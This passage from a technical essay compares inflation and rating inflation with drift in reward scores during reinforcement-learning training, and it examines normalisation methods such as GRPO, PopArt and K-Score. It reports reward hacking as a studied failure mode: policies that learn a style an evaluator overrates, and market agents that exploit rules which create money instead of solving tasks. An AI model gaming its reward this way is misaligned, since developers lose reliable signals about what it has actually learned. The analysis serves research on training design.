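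A 2023 version of *Inflation Distorts Relative Prices* also helps explain why earlier researchers often found little evidence of this distortion. Prices of similar products differ for many good reasons, such as quality and cost, and these differences make up much of the total spread. The inefficient part of the spread rose and fell with inflation, but the total spread did not.

The 2026 paper by the same three economists estimates how much these distortions reduce productivity. In Britain, the loss is smallest when inflation is 1.8%. It is at most 0.02% of productivity within one percentage point of that rate, and about 1% a year at 8 points above or below it. The estimates were similar for goods and services, although the prices of goods change much more often.

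Adam and colleagues also explain why their result might differ from that of Nakamura and colleagues. They fitted a conventional model to the British data by matching averages such as the frequency and size of price changes. In this model, inflation 8 points too high caused a loss of only 0.06%. Their own method recovered this small loss when they applied it to artificial data from the model, so it doesn't automatically produce large numbers. They conclude that one can infer little about how the gaps respond to inflation from the average frequency and size of price changes. Nakamura and colleagues had also matched how the size of changes varies with inflation, but Adam and colleagues argue that this doesn't determine the loss either.

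Neither side has settled the matter. The American data cover a real episode of high inflation but provide only indirect evidence of price gaps. The British estimate compares products with different price trends as a substitute for comparing economies with different inflation rates. This works only if, among similar products, those with steeper trends don't also have more erratic costs or stickier prices. Fashionable clothing could easily violate that assumption, since its price may be both falling and erratic.

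Studies of the total spread of prices differ on where inflation starts to matter. Adam and colleagues summarise a 2019 study of Argentina, in which the spread responded weakly to inflation below 10% and strongly above it. A 2025 study by Sara-Zaror found nearly the reverse. The spread responded sharply as inflation moved away from zero in either direction, and more weakly further out. These studies adjusted for fixed differences between products, which may not remove every legitimate reason for prices to differ. The largest disagreements concern high inflation. Close to 2%, even the British estimate implies that staggered pricing causes almost no loss.

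### How a price index measures the general movement

Lucas's furniture maker would have no problem if she knew how much prices in general had risen, since she could subtract that from the rise in her own. Statistical offices publish price indices for purposes like this. The simplest kind tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. Suppose the basket contains 10 loaves at £2 and 5 coffees at £4, so it costs £40. A year later a loaf costs £2.20 and a coffee £5, so the same basket costs £47 and the index has risen by 17.5%.

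Dividing each price's growth factor by the index's growth factor gives the relative change. Bread has gone up by 10% and the index by 17.5%, and 1.10/1.175 is about 0.94, so bread has become about 6% cheaper relative to the basket. Coffee has gone up by 25%, so it has become about 6% more expensive.

This division depends on the choice of basket. Suppose only coffee had gone up, to £5, and bread still cost £2. The basket would cost £45 and measured inflation would be 12.5%, although only one price had changed. Bread would appear 11% cheaper relative to the basket. An index is a weighted average, so a large change in one relative price shows up partly as general inflation.

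A fixed basket also becomes outdated, because people buy less of what has become expensive. Suppose after the first set of price rises people buy 15 loaves and 3 coffees. That basket would have cost £42 at the old prices and costs £48 at the new ones, a rise of 14.3% instead of 17.5%. The original basket overstates the rise in the cost of living because it leaves out the switch to bread, while the new basket tends to understate it. Some indices therefore average the two.

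Statistical offices can keep the basket current by chaining. They measure the change from one period to the next with a recent basket, then multiply the changes together. This can introduce an error called chain drift, in which the index doesn't return to its starting point even though every price has. Suppose bread stays at £2, while coffee goes on sale for one month at £2 and then returns to £4. Before the sale people buy 10 loaves and 5 coffees, and during the sale they stock up on 20 coffees.

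In the first month, the old basket falls from £40 to £30, so the index drops to 0.75. In the second month, the sale basket rises from £60 to £100, a factor of 1.67. Multiplying the two gives 1.25, a rise of 25% over the two months, although both prices are back where they started. The rise had more weight than the fall because people bought many more coffees during the sale than before it. If the same sale happened again, the error would grow to 56%. Changing the basket only once a year reduces the problem, as does comparing all the periods with one another instead of only neighbouring ones.

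Changes in the quality of the goods in the basket cause a different difficulty. If a £550 phone replaces a £500 model, the price rises by 10%, but if the new phone is also 10% better, the price adjusted for quality hasn't changed. Adam and colleagues write this adjusted price as $P/Q$, the price divided by a quality level. Nobody observes $Q$ directly. One common method compares the prices of many models on sale at the same time to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or screen size. Underestimating the improvement makes the index overstate inflation, and overestimating it does the reverse.

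Friedman pointed out that indices are also published late, and that contracts linked to them usually apply the figures after a further delay. If inflation is 20% a year and a wage follows the index six months late, the wage is always about 9% too low. When inflation is steady, the employer and worker can correct for this by starting from a wage about 10% higher. If inflation might turn out to be anywhere from 5% to 35%, the right allowance could be anything from 2% to 16%, and they have to choose it in advance.

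## How far the comparison with inflation holds for reward scores

If every price doubles, a coffee still costs two loaves, and people can choose between coffee and bread as before. It is tempting to say the same about rewards: if every score drifts upwards, the better answer still scores higher, so the policy still learns the right thing. But Hayek, Lucas and Friedman wrote about goods and money. Extending their conclusions to reward scores is an inference, and it needs four premises:

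1. The drift is the same for everything the learner compares.
2. The learner sees those things on the same scale.
3. The drift does not depend on what the learner does.
4. The scale has no ceiling.

People compare prices by their ratio, while training uses the differences between scores. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so inflation of 50% adds about 0.41 to the logarithm of every price. A general rise in prices therefore corresponds to a shift, which adds the same amount to every score. A stretch, which widens every gap between scores by the same factor, would correspond to expensive goods rising by a larger percentage than cheap ones. That would distort an economy, but group normalisation removes a stretch in scores, so training can tolerate it better than a market can.

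### Is the drift the same for everything?

Firms change prices at different times, so prices don't all rise together. Ratings are a closer parallel to rewards than prices are, because a rating is also a score that somebody assigns. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

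The freelancers might have improved, so Filippas and colleagues looked for a second measure of employer satisfaction. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. Actual ratings rose from 3.96 to 4.86, while predicted ratings rose only to 4.25. They attribute the difference, 67.7% of the rise, to lower standards. With a model trained on reviews from the middle of the period, the figure was 56.6%.

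The paper calls these estimates lower bounds, because praise in the text may have become inflated too. But another error pushes the estimates up. Text is an imperfect guide to satisfaction, so the model's predictions stay close to the average of its training data. If the work had really improved by a full star, the predictions might have risen by only half a star, and the method would have counted the other half as inflation.

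The platform's private ratings are better evidence. For a time it also asked employers for an assessment that no freelancer or other employer would see. Over nine months, the private scores fell while the public scores for the same contracts rose slightly. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave more than 4 stars in public.

Some ratings rose more than others. Reviews containing "terrible" averaged 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Reviews containing "good job" averaged about 4.6 or more in 2008, so they could rise by at most 0.4. The gap between the two therefore shrank from at least 3.2 stars to at most 2.6.

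Employers also differ in how reluctant they are to give a bad rating, so two freelancers who do equally poor work can get different ratings. Subtracting an average rating doesn't correct this, just as it can't correct the scores in a group of answers split between two evaluators. The first premise is safest when a single evaluator scores every answer to a prompt, but even then it fails if the evaluator starts to favour one kind of answer.

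### Are the answers scored on the same scale?

Lucas's furniture maker has no up-to-date price index to subtract from the rise in her own price. GRPO has an equivalent in the group mean, which always reflects the evaluator's current offset. PPO's value function is much like the furniture maker. When an answer scores 2 points more than the value function predicted, the answer may be unusually good or the evaluator may be scoring every answer higher than before.

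The group mean also rises when the answers improve. If every answer becomes 1 point better, the mean rises by 1 and the advantages stay the same, just as they would if the evaluator had become 1 point more lenient. This doesn't harm the update, which depends only on how the current answers compare with each other. But the advantages in each group average zero throughout training, so they can't be used to tell whether the policy has improved.

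Statistical offices have the same difficulty when a better phone replaces an older model. Filippas and colleagues note that statisticians usually avoid it by tracking the price of a basket of basic goods, assuming that a loaf of bread gives people the same satisfaction in 2020 as in 2000. An online labour market has no such standard transaction, and neither does a training run unless the developer keeps some fixed answers to score again.

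A group mean also covers much less than a price index. In Hayek's example, firms can use prices to compare tin with everything else they might buy, but group-normalised scores can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt. They can't show that medical questions need more training than poems, because every group with any spread in its scores gets advantages of the same overall size.

### Does the learner cause the drift?

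A small firm has almost no effect on inflation. If chairs from one workshop make up a thousandth of the basket and their price rises by 10%, the index rises by 0.01%. The policy, by contrast, writes every answer in the group, so when it learns a style that the evaluator overrates, it raises the average score itself. The experiments on over-optimisation described earlier show how far this can go. The third premise therefore fails in the cases that worry developers most, where the policy exploits its evaluator.

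In the rating market, the use of the scores caused them to drift. In March 2015, the platform announced that it would start showing averages of the private ratings on freelancers' profiles. It updated each average only after five new ratings, so freelancers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings began to rise at once, while the ratings predicted from the text of the reviews changed little. The gap between actual and predicted ratings grew by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. Filippas and colleagues found nearly the same increase when they compared each employer's ratings before and after the change, so a change in the mix of employers can't explain it.

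Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so the researchers conclude that many didn't want to harm a freelancer's prospects. They also argue that inflation reinforces itself, because each bad rating does more damage as bad ratings become rarer, which makes employers even more reluctant to give them.

Their mathematical model supports this feedback only in part. In its basic version, an employer who receives bad work reports it truthfully unless

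$$b \le c_i\,\Delta w$$

In this formula, $b$ is the benefit the employer gets from telling the truth, $\Delta w$ is the wage a freelancer loses through a bad rating, and $c_i$ is the share of that loss the employer feels. Suppose half the freelancers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If all employers are honest, $\Delta w$ is 0.36 of the value of a good job. If nearly all of them hide bad work, $\Delta w$ falls to 0.18, because a good rating is then weak evidence of a freelancer's quality. The penalty shrinks as ratings inflate, so the inflation slows. In an extended version, employers always report disastrous work. A bad rating becomes a worse sign as ratings inflate, which is closer to the verbal argument.

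A reward model has no reluctance to hurt anyone, so this mechanism doesn't carry over to it. But the experiment shows that a score can start to drift because it acquires consequences. Reward scores have consequences from the first training step, since they determine which answers become more common.

### Does the scale have a ceiling?

Filippas and colleagues point out that a sandwich that used to cost $0.50 may now cost $12, which couldn't happen if prices had to stay below $1. Star ratings do have a maximum, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% at the start of their data to 85% at the end. They note that raising every score by a fixed amount and then shrinking the scores towards a higher average would lose no information, because the change can be reversed. But once excellent and adequate freelancers all have 5 stars, no statistical correction can separate them.

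To measure the loss, they estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between freelancers and how much was noise. The share of noise rose from 0.32 to 0.70. Using this rise to measure the loss assumes that the true differences between freelancers stayed equally large. The number of jobs per freelancer may also have affected the result. If ratings were pure noise, the method would put the noise share at 0.5 for freelancers with two jobs in a quarter and 0.8 for those with five. If freelancers completed more jobs per quarter in later years, the measured share would have risen even with no change in the ratings. The researchers got similar results when they required different minimum numbers of jobs, but this doesn't fully remove the concern.

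Whether the fourth premise holds for rewards depends on the evaluator. The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons can usually keep rising, as prices can. Rubrics and judges that score from 1 to 10 have a maximum, as star ratings do. Filippas and colleagues expect that raising the maximum would help only for a while. If an evaluator keeps becoming more lenient, its scores will eventually bunch at the new maximum too.

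### Learning systems that use money

In some learning systems, rewards are literally prices. John Holland's bucket brigade, from the 1980s, consists of many simple rules that compete to act. Each rule has a strength, which it uses as money to bid for its turn. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that acted just before it and set up the situation. When the system reaches a goal, the active rules receive an outside reward. Over many rounds, the payments pass part of this reward back to the rules that made the success possible.

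Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber write in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system did not conserve credit, so money could arise from nothing and cause inflation. In 1987, Schmidhuber proposed systems in which the total amount of money could change only through outside rewards and consumption. Eric Baum's Hayek machine added strict property rights. One agent at a time owns the whole "world". The highest bidder buys the world from its current owner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. An agent becomes richer only if it leaves the world worth more than it paid.

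Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested such a system on a puzzle about copying a stack of coloured blocks. The system solved almost all random puzzles with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods managed stacks of at most 8. Baum and Durdanovic then broke the conservation rule in several ways. Each time, the agents learned to exploit whatever created money instead of solving the puzzles. When money leaked out of the system too quickly, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents.

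Conservation alone doesn't make these economies reliable. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the Hayek machine, and their version typically reached stacks of five blocks and then stopped improving. They reported that keeping the system stable "still seems to remain an art".

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, show how an auction can create money by accident. They used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. This normally encourages honest bids, but in their market the previous owner receives the highest bid. If the top two bids are 100 and 2, the winner pays 2 and the previous owner receives 100, so the auction creates 98 units. The winner can therefore overbid at no cost to itself, which makes the previous owner's action look more valuable than it was.

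Their remedy was to give every agent a clone with the same abilities. In equilibrium, the two bid the same amount, so the payment equals the receipt. In practice, the bids were partly random and often differed. The researchers tested the system on a row of positions with a reward at the right-hand end. When the previous owner still received the highest bid, the agents that moved left outbid those that moved right, with or without clones. The fastest-learning version used clones and set both the payment and the receipt to the second-highest bid.

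New money does much harm in the auction, while Hume's overnight doubling did none, probably because of who receives it. Hume's doubling increases everyone's money in the same proportion at the same moment. In the auction, the new money goes to particular agents as a result of particular actions, so it changes relative prices and rewards the behaviour that created it. This violates both the first premise and the third. A policy that discovers a style that a learned evaluator overrates gains in a similar way, although these papers concern payments between agents, not evaluator errors.

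Conservation rules don't protect against such an evaluator. They stop agents from creating money in trades with one another, but they don't constrain the outside reward. Chang and colleagues describe the currency as ultimately "grounded in the reward". If a lenient evaluator sets that reward, the agents can pursue the wrong thing even when every internal payment balances.

Even a uniform doubling of the outside reward would take time to pass through such a market. Suppose five agents act in sequence and only the last one collects the reward. The last agent can raise its bid first, which increases the fourth agent's income and lets it raise its own bid, and so on back to the first. The first agent's income changes only after the other four have raised their bids. Until then, some bids reflect the old scale and others the new, much like prices when some shops update in January and others in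 July.

Prices can also be passed back through a network of producers with many goods. Suppose a kilogram of flour makes two loaves, and each loaf sells for £2. If we ignore other costs, the flour is worth £4 to the baker. If a kilogram of flour takes 1.25 kilograms of wheat, a kilogram of wheat is worth £3.20 to the miller. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, write this rule as

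$$\text{price offered for inputs} = D \cdot p$$

Here $p$ lists the prices of the outputs, and $D$ gives the extra amount of each output that one more unit of each input would produce. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the prices of raw materials from consumers' bids. Training a neural network uses the same chain rule to propagate an error back through the layers.

These prices can serve as rewards. Suppose the miller sends half her flour to a baker who pays £4 and half to one who pays £3. The average is £3.50, so the first baker pays 50p above it and the second 50p below. These differences correspond to advantages, because they show that the miller should send more flour to the first baker. If all consumers double their bids, the differences double but still favour the first baker. If only the second baker's customers double their bids, he can offer £6 for flour and the miller will send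 more to him.

This is the right response if those customers value his bread more, but not if they have only changed how they express value. The rule gives the same prices in both cases, so it can show how a reward passes through a system but not whether the original reward was sound. It also works only if output prices are stable enough for producers to predict.

### What the economics adds

Lucas's formula suggests that developers should worry less about how far a scale has moved than about how predictable and how even the movement is. To apply it to rewards, suppose that an answer's score is

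$$s_i = q_i + b + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the answer's quality, $b$ is an offset shared by the group, and $e_i$ is the part of the drift that affects only answer $i$. Suppose all three are independent and quality has a variance of 1. A learner can compare each score with a prediction based on past scores, or with the mean of the current group. The table gives the share of the variance in these differences that comes from quality.

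| Variance of unpredictable common drift | Variance of uneven drift | Compared with a prediction | Compared with the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 80% | 80% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 10% | 80% |
| 9 | 4 | 7% | 20% |

As with steady inflation, the size of a predictable drift doesn't matter, because a prediction can include it. An unpredictable drift makes the prediction wrong, but if the whole group shares the drift, it doesn't affect how each score compares with the group mean. This is the argument for using an index measured at the same time as the scores, and it matches Friedman's complaint that wages linked to a late index are always wrong when inflation is volatile.

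Uneven drift reduces the information in both comparisons. The formula probably understates the harm because it treats $e_i$ as noise that the learner can't influence, just as Lucas's seller can't influence the general price level. But if $e_i$ is a bonus for a particular style, the policy can increase its reward by writing more answers in that style.

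## Rescaling rewards during training

Group normalisation estimates the evaluator's scale separately for each prompt. Developers can instead estimate the scale from past scores, which works even with one answer per prompt, or limit the scale while training the reward model. Each method removes some kinds of drift, but also removes information from the scores.

### Running mean and standard deviation

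The simplest method keeps a running average of the scores, $\mu$, and of their squares, $\nu$. Each new score $r$ updates both:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta r \qquad\quad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta r^2 \qquad\quad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

Training then uses $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ in place of $r$. $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores lose their influence. If $\beta$ is constant, roughly the last $1/\beta$ scores have most of the influence. If $\beta$ is $1/t$ for the $t$-th score, $\mu$ is the ordinary average of all scores so far.

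With a constant $\beta$, the running statistics eventually absorb any shift or stretch that all prompts share, but until then they still reflect the old scale. Suppose scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, $\beta$ is 0.01, and the evaluator suddenly becomes 3 points more lenient. Half of the shift remains in the normalised scores after 69 more answers, and 5% after 300. The running standard deviation is also temporarily inflated because it mixes scores from both scales. Halfway through the adjustment, the running variance is $1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 3^2 = 3.25$, so $\sigma$ is 1.8 and real differences in quality shrink to 55% of their proper size.

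An ordinary average adapts far more slowly. After 10,000 scores on the old scale and 1,000 on the new one, the average has moved by only an eleventh of the shift. Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, point out that such an average grows steadily more precise if the true mean is fixed, but lags when the mean changes because it never discards old observations.

If the scale drifts steadily, an exponential average lags by a constant amount. For example, when scores rise by 0.001 per answer and $\beta$ is 0.01, the average stays about 0.1 too low.

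A larger $\beta$ shortens the lag but makes the average noisier and gives each score more weight in the average it is compared with. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues prove that if each score enters the statistics before it is normalised, the absolute value of the normalised score cannot exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$. This limit is about 100 for a $\beta$ of 0.0001 and about 10 for 0.01. For 0.5 it is 1, so even an answer with an extreme score would hardly stand out.

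A running mean over all prompts leaves the offsets between prompts in place, so they still add noise to the updates.

### PopArt

A value function, like the one in PPO, predicts returns, and learning becomes difficult when the size of those returns changes greatly. Van Hasselt and colleagues faced this problem in Atari games. DQN, an earlier system, had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a ghost worth 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted as 1. This made training stable, but the agent maximised the number of rewards rather than their total.

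Their method, PopArt, trains the network to predict normalised returns and converts its output back to the original units. If $h(x)$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, the prediction is

$$f(x) = \sigma\,(w \cdot h(x) + b) + \mu$$

The difficulty is that updating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ changes every prediction at once, including those that were already correct. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer at the same moment. For each new return, it takes three steps:

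1. Update the running mean and standard deviation to $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$.
2. Replace $w$ with $\dfrac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w$ and $b$ with $\dfrac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$.
3. Train the network on the return normalised with $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$.

Suppose $\mu$ is 5, $\sigma$ is 2 and the network's normalised output is 0.5, so it predicts a return of 6. If $\mu$ becomes 8 and $\sigma$ becomes 4, the same output would predict a return of 10. After the adjustment, the output is −0.5, which still predicts a return of 6.

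PopArt mainly keeps updates to the network from being too large or too small. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that under plain gradient descent, doubling the returns quadruples the updates to the lower layers, because the prediction errors and the last layer's weights both double. With PopArt, they could stop clipping Atari rewards without lowering overall performance.

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested PopArt on Catch, a small game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a ball. The test used A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play. When all rewards were multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 alone and 0.996 with PopArt. When the rewards were very small, both versions scored near zero.

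The failure with small rewards may have come from other parts of the algorithm. If the advantages are converted back to their original units before the policy update, a fixed-size term in the objective, such as a bonus for random exploration, can outweigh them. Implementations may also set a minimum variance for numerical stability. A minimum of 0.0001 would keep $\sigma$ at 0.01 or more, ten times a reward of 0.001.

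Luo's multiplier stayed the same throughout each run, so the test measures tolerance of different scales, not of drift. When an evaluator drifts, PopArt's preservation of old predictions can be a disadvantage. Suppose the evaluator starts adding 3 points to every answer's score. Once $\mu$ has risen by 3, a network without PopArt's adjustment would predict 3 points more for everything, which is correct. PopArt cancels this correction, so the network has to learn the new level from further examples. The same happens if the evaluator stretches its scale. Preserving predictions makes sense when the policy has found larger rewards in some situations and the predictions for the others are still correct. However, the running statistics don't show whether this has happened or the evaluator has become more lenient.

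Another of Luo's experiments shows how much harm old statistics can do. Disco103, an update rule found by automated search, carries a memory from one update to the next. Luo took the memory of an agent trained on rewards with a scale of 1,000 and gave it to new agents whose rewards had a scale of 0.001. The new agents scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo restored the old memory after every update. With a memory from the right scale, the corresponding scores were 0.90 and 0.93. Letting the old memory change therefore removed much of the damage, but not all of it.

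### K-Score

A fixed $\beta$ is a guess about how fast the scale moves. Xia and Li replace the running average with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements. They treat each return $G_t$, the total reward from a given step onwards, as a noisy reading of a hidden level $x_t$ that takes a small random step each time:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + w_t \qquad\qquad G_t = x_t + v_t$$

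The steps $w_t$ have variance $Q$, and the noise $v_t$ has variance $R$. The filter keeps an estimate of the level, $\hat{x}$, and the variance of its error, $P$. When a return arrives, it does the following:

1. Add $Q$ to $P$, because the level may have moved since the last return.
2. Compute the gain, $K = P/(P+R)$.
3. Move the estimate $\hat{x}$ by $K(G_t - \hat{x})$.
4. Multiply $P$ by $1-K$, because the new return has reduced the uncertainty.
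5. Pass $(G_t - \hat{x})/\sqrt{P+\epsilon}$ to the training algorithm, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant.

For example, suppose the estimate is 5, $P$ is 0.5, $Q$ is 0.1 and $R$ is 0.4, and the next return is 8. $P$ rises to 0.6, so the gain is 0.6. The estimate then rises to 6.8, $P$ falls to 0.24, and the normalised return is $1.2/\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 2.4. The gain is the share of a surprise that the filter treats as a lasting change in the level. It has the same form as the share of a price surprise that Lucas's furniture maker attributes to her own market.

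If $Q$ and $R$ are fixed, the filter's $K$ and $P$ depend on how many returns have arrived but not on their values. Both soon settle, after which the filter is an exponential average with $\beta = K$. With $R = 1$ and $Q = 0.0001$, $K$ settles at about 0.01. The filter then removes a shift no faster than a running mean would, and it doesn't remove a stretch at all, because doubling the returns leaves $P$ unchanged.

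An adaptive version re-estimates $R$ from the size of recent prediction errors, which partly corrects for a change in the scale of returns. When $Q$ is much smaller than $R$, $P$ settles near $\sqrt{QR}$. If the returns grow by a factor of $a$, $R$ grows by a factor of $a^2$ and $P$ by a factor of $a$, but the divisor grows by a factor of only $\sqrt{a}$. A fourfold increase in returns would therefore still double the signal that reaches the policy.

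Xia and Li compared the filter with a running mean and standard deviation in PPO. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, training reached the target in 77 episodes instead of 306. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, it took 750 episodes instead of 991.

These results are weak evidence about evaluator drift. The reward rules stayed the same in both tasks, so the returns changed only because the agent's behaviour did. Xia and Li also chose $Q$ and $R$ for the fixed filter by searching on each task, and they report one number per setting with no measure of spread. With $R = 1$, training on CartPole took about 70 episodes for values of $Q$ up to 0.01, then 170 for 0.1 and 98 for 1. This irregular pattern suggests that chance affected the results considerably. Part of the gain could also come from a larger signal. With $R = 1$ and $Q = 0.0001$, the filter divides by about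 0.1, while the running method divides by the returns' standard deviation, which is probably much larger. In some training set-ups, a larger signal would have the same effect as a higher learning rate.

### Keeping a reward model's scores near zero

A developer can also control the scale earlier, while training the reward model. The penalty on large scores that Fan and colleagues use, mentioned at the start, is a small constant $c$ times the squares of the scores. For a preferred answer with score $s_+$ and a rejected one with score $s_-$, it can be rewritten as

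$$c\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2) \;=\; c\left(2m^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2\right)$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the two scores and $d$ is the gap between them. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on $d$, so nothing opposes the pull of $m$ towards zero. Even a tiny $c$ eventually turns scores of 103 and 101 into something close to 1 and −1.

The penalty also limits the gap. If the first answer is labeled better every time, Bradley-Terry training alone would widen the gap forever. With the penalty, the gap stops growing when the chance of the opposite verdict, $\text{sigmoid}(-d)$, equals $cd$. For a $c$ of 0.01, the limit is about 3.4, which means a 97% chance that the first answer wins.

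Fan and colleagues trained a reward model with and without the penalty and measured its improvement on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer. The average improvement was 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it, but the best results on the individual parts of the benchmark, such as maths and safety, were slightly higher without the penalty. Each figure is the peak over the whole run, so the parts could peak at different times, and the researchers report that gains on some parts often came with losses on others. The penalty helped most clearly in picking the best of several answers to a maths problem, where it raised the improvement from 2.8 points to a little over 5.

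The penalty puts the midpoint at zero for every prompt, whether its answers are mostly good or mostly bad. This removes arbitrary offsets between prompts, but it also removes real differences in how good their answers are. The meaning of a score can still change over time, too. If a developer retrains the reward model on the policy's later, better answers, those answers will centre on zero, and an answer that used to score 2 may score 0 because the standard has risen.

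### One scale for each group or for the whole batch

A group's standard deviation is always up to date, but it comes from only a few answers and can be tiny. Suppose 11 of 12 answers score 0.80 and the other scores 0.79. If the gap is $\delta$, the odd answer lies $\frac{11}{12}\delta$ below the mean, and the standard deviation is $\frac{\sqrt{11}}{12}\delta$. Its advantage is

$$-\frac{11\,\delta/12}{\sqrt{11}\,\delta/12} \;=\; -\sqrt{11} \;\approx\; -3.32$$

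The gap cancels out, so the answer would still get −3.32 if it had scored 0.10. No answer in a group of 12 can get an advantage larger than 3.32 in either direction. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved the same limit for running statistics, with a $\beta$ of 1/12.

Dividing by one scale for the whole batch avoids the problem. If the typical deviation from the group mean across the batch is 0.2, the answer that scored 0.79 gets an advantage of about −0.05, and one that scored 0.10 would get about −3.2. The scale still has no lag, because it is computed only from the current step's scores. Lin and colleagues add that a common scale preserves the ratios between advantages, so it changes the length of the step but not its direction. They need a common scale because their method weights some groups more than others, and dividing each group by its own standard deviation would cancel the weights.

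With a batch scale, as noted earlier, a prompt gains influence if the evaluator stretches its scores more than those of other prompts. Developers therefore have to decide which error is worse. A gap of 0.01 may be evaluator noise on a normal scale or a real difference on a scale that the evaluator has compressed. The scores are identical in both cases, so no rescaling rule can enlarge the real difference and ignore the noise. Adding a larger constant to each group's standard deviation does not remove this tradeoff. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the −3.32 to about −0.09, but it would also weaken the signal from a group whose scores had shrunk by a factor of ten.

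*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), by Li, Jiang and colleagues, shows when group normalisation severely amplifies a small reward. They trained models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit threads where several people had answered the same request. One possible reward for a title is the share of those people who named it. If 40 people replied, a title that one of them named gets a reward of 0.025 and a title that all of them named gets 1. But if only one list in a group contains a rewarded title, group normalisation gives that list the same advantage whether the reward was 0.025 or 1, so it can amplify a single person's vote 40-fold.

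If rewards are either 0 or 1, their standard deviation in a group of eight is either zero or between 0.33 and 0.5, so the divisor, when it isn't zero, varies by a factor of at most 1.51. Li and colleagues therefore gave a title 1 point if anybody in the thread had named it. The drawback is that a title with one vote counts as much as a title with 40.

One of the team's runs with the averaged reward collapsed, with its KL divergence from the starting model rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally on the same kind of reward once the team also controlled list length. In that setting, group scaling gave better results than batch scaling for both rewards. The 40-fold amplification is possible but doesn't seem typical.

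### A different objective

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes what training maximises. The effect is easiest to see when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of its scores is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting the mean gives an expected update in the direction $\nabla p$, which raises the success rate. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation turns this into

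$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;=\; \nabla\left(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\right)$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the prompts and not the average success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues and work out what happens in small groups.

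The two objectives can rank updates differently. Suppose an update could raise the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 60%, or on another from 1% to 5%. The average success rate favours the first prompt, where the gain is 10 percentage points rather than 4. On the arcsine scale, the gains are 0.20 and 0.25, so GRPO favours the second, harder prompt. GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always solves, because the formula is symmetric around 50%.

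Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the total weight on prompts with extreme success rates from 13.9% to 24.7%. With groups of eight answers, 44% of groups would be entirely right or entirely wrong and so provide no training signal. They also simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable success probability. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, made little progress on them. So the changed objective can be useful if the developer wants more weight on prompts with extreme success rates.

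Dividing by the group's standard deviation is riskier when the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose the policy always solves a prompt, but the checker rejects 2% of correct answers. About a fifth of the groups of 12 will contain exactly one rejected answer, which will get an advantage of −3.32 instead of the −0.92 it would get without the division. In an evenly split group, where the marks are much more informative, the division only raises the size of the advantages from 0.5 to 1. If the checker's mistakes fall mostly on one style of answer, training will discourage that style.

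The limit on the size of advantages also means that a rare correct answer gets a smaller advantage than it would if rewards were normalised with the true mean and standard deviation. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, the true values would give a correct answer an advantage of 4.36, but in a group of eight it can get at most $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that normalisation doesn't remove this kind of error, though their analysis covers only groups with both right and wrong answers. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the expected update over all groups is still correct apart from the constant factor mentioned earlier, so "biased" is too strong a word in that case.

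Their remedy keeps a running estimate of how often the policy succeeds, updates it with a Kalman-style rule, and uses it to give hard prompts more weight. This improved results on five maths benchmarks. If the judge's scale drifts, however, such an estimate would bring back the lag that group normalisation avoids, because a more lenient judge would make every prompt look easier.

### Losing the level of the group

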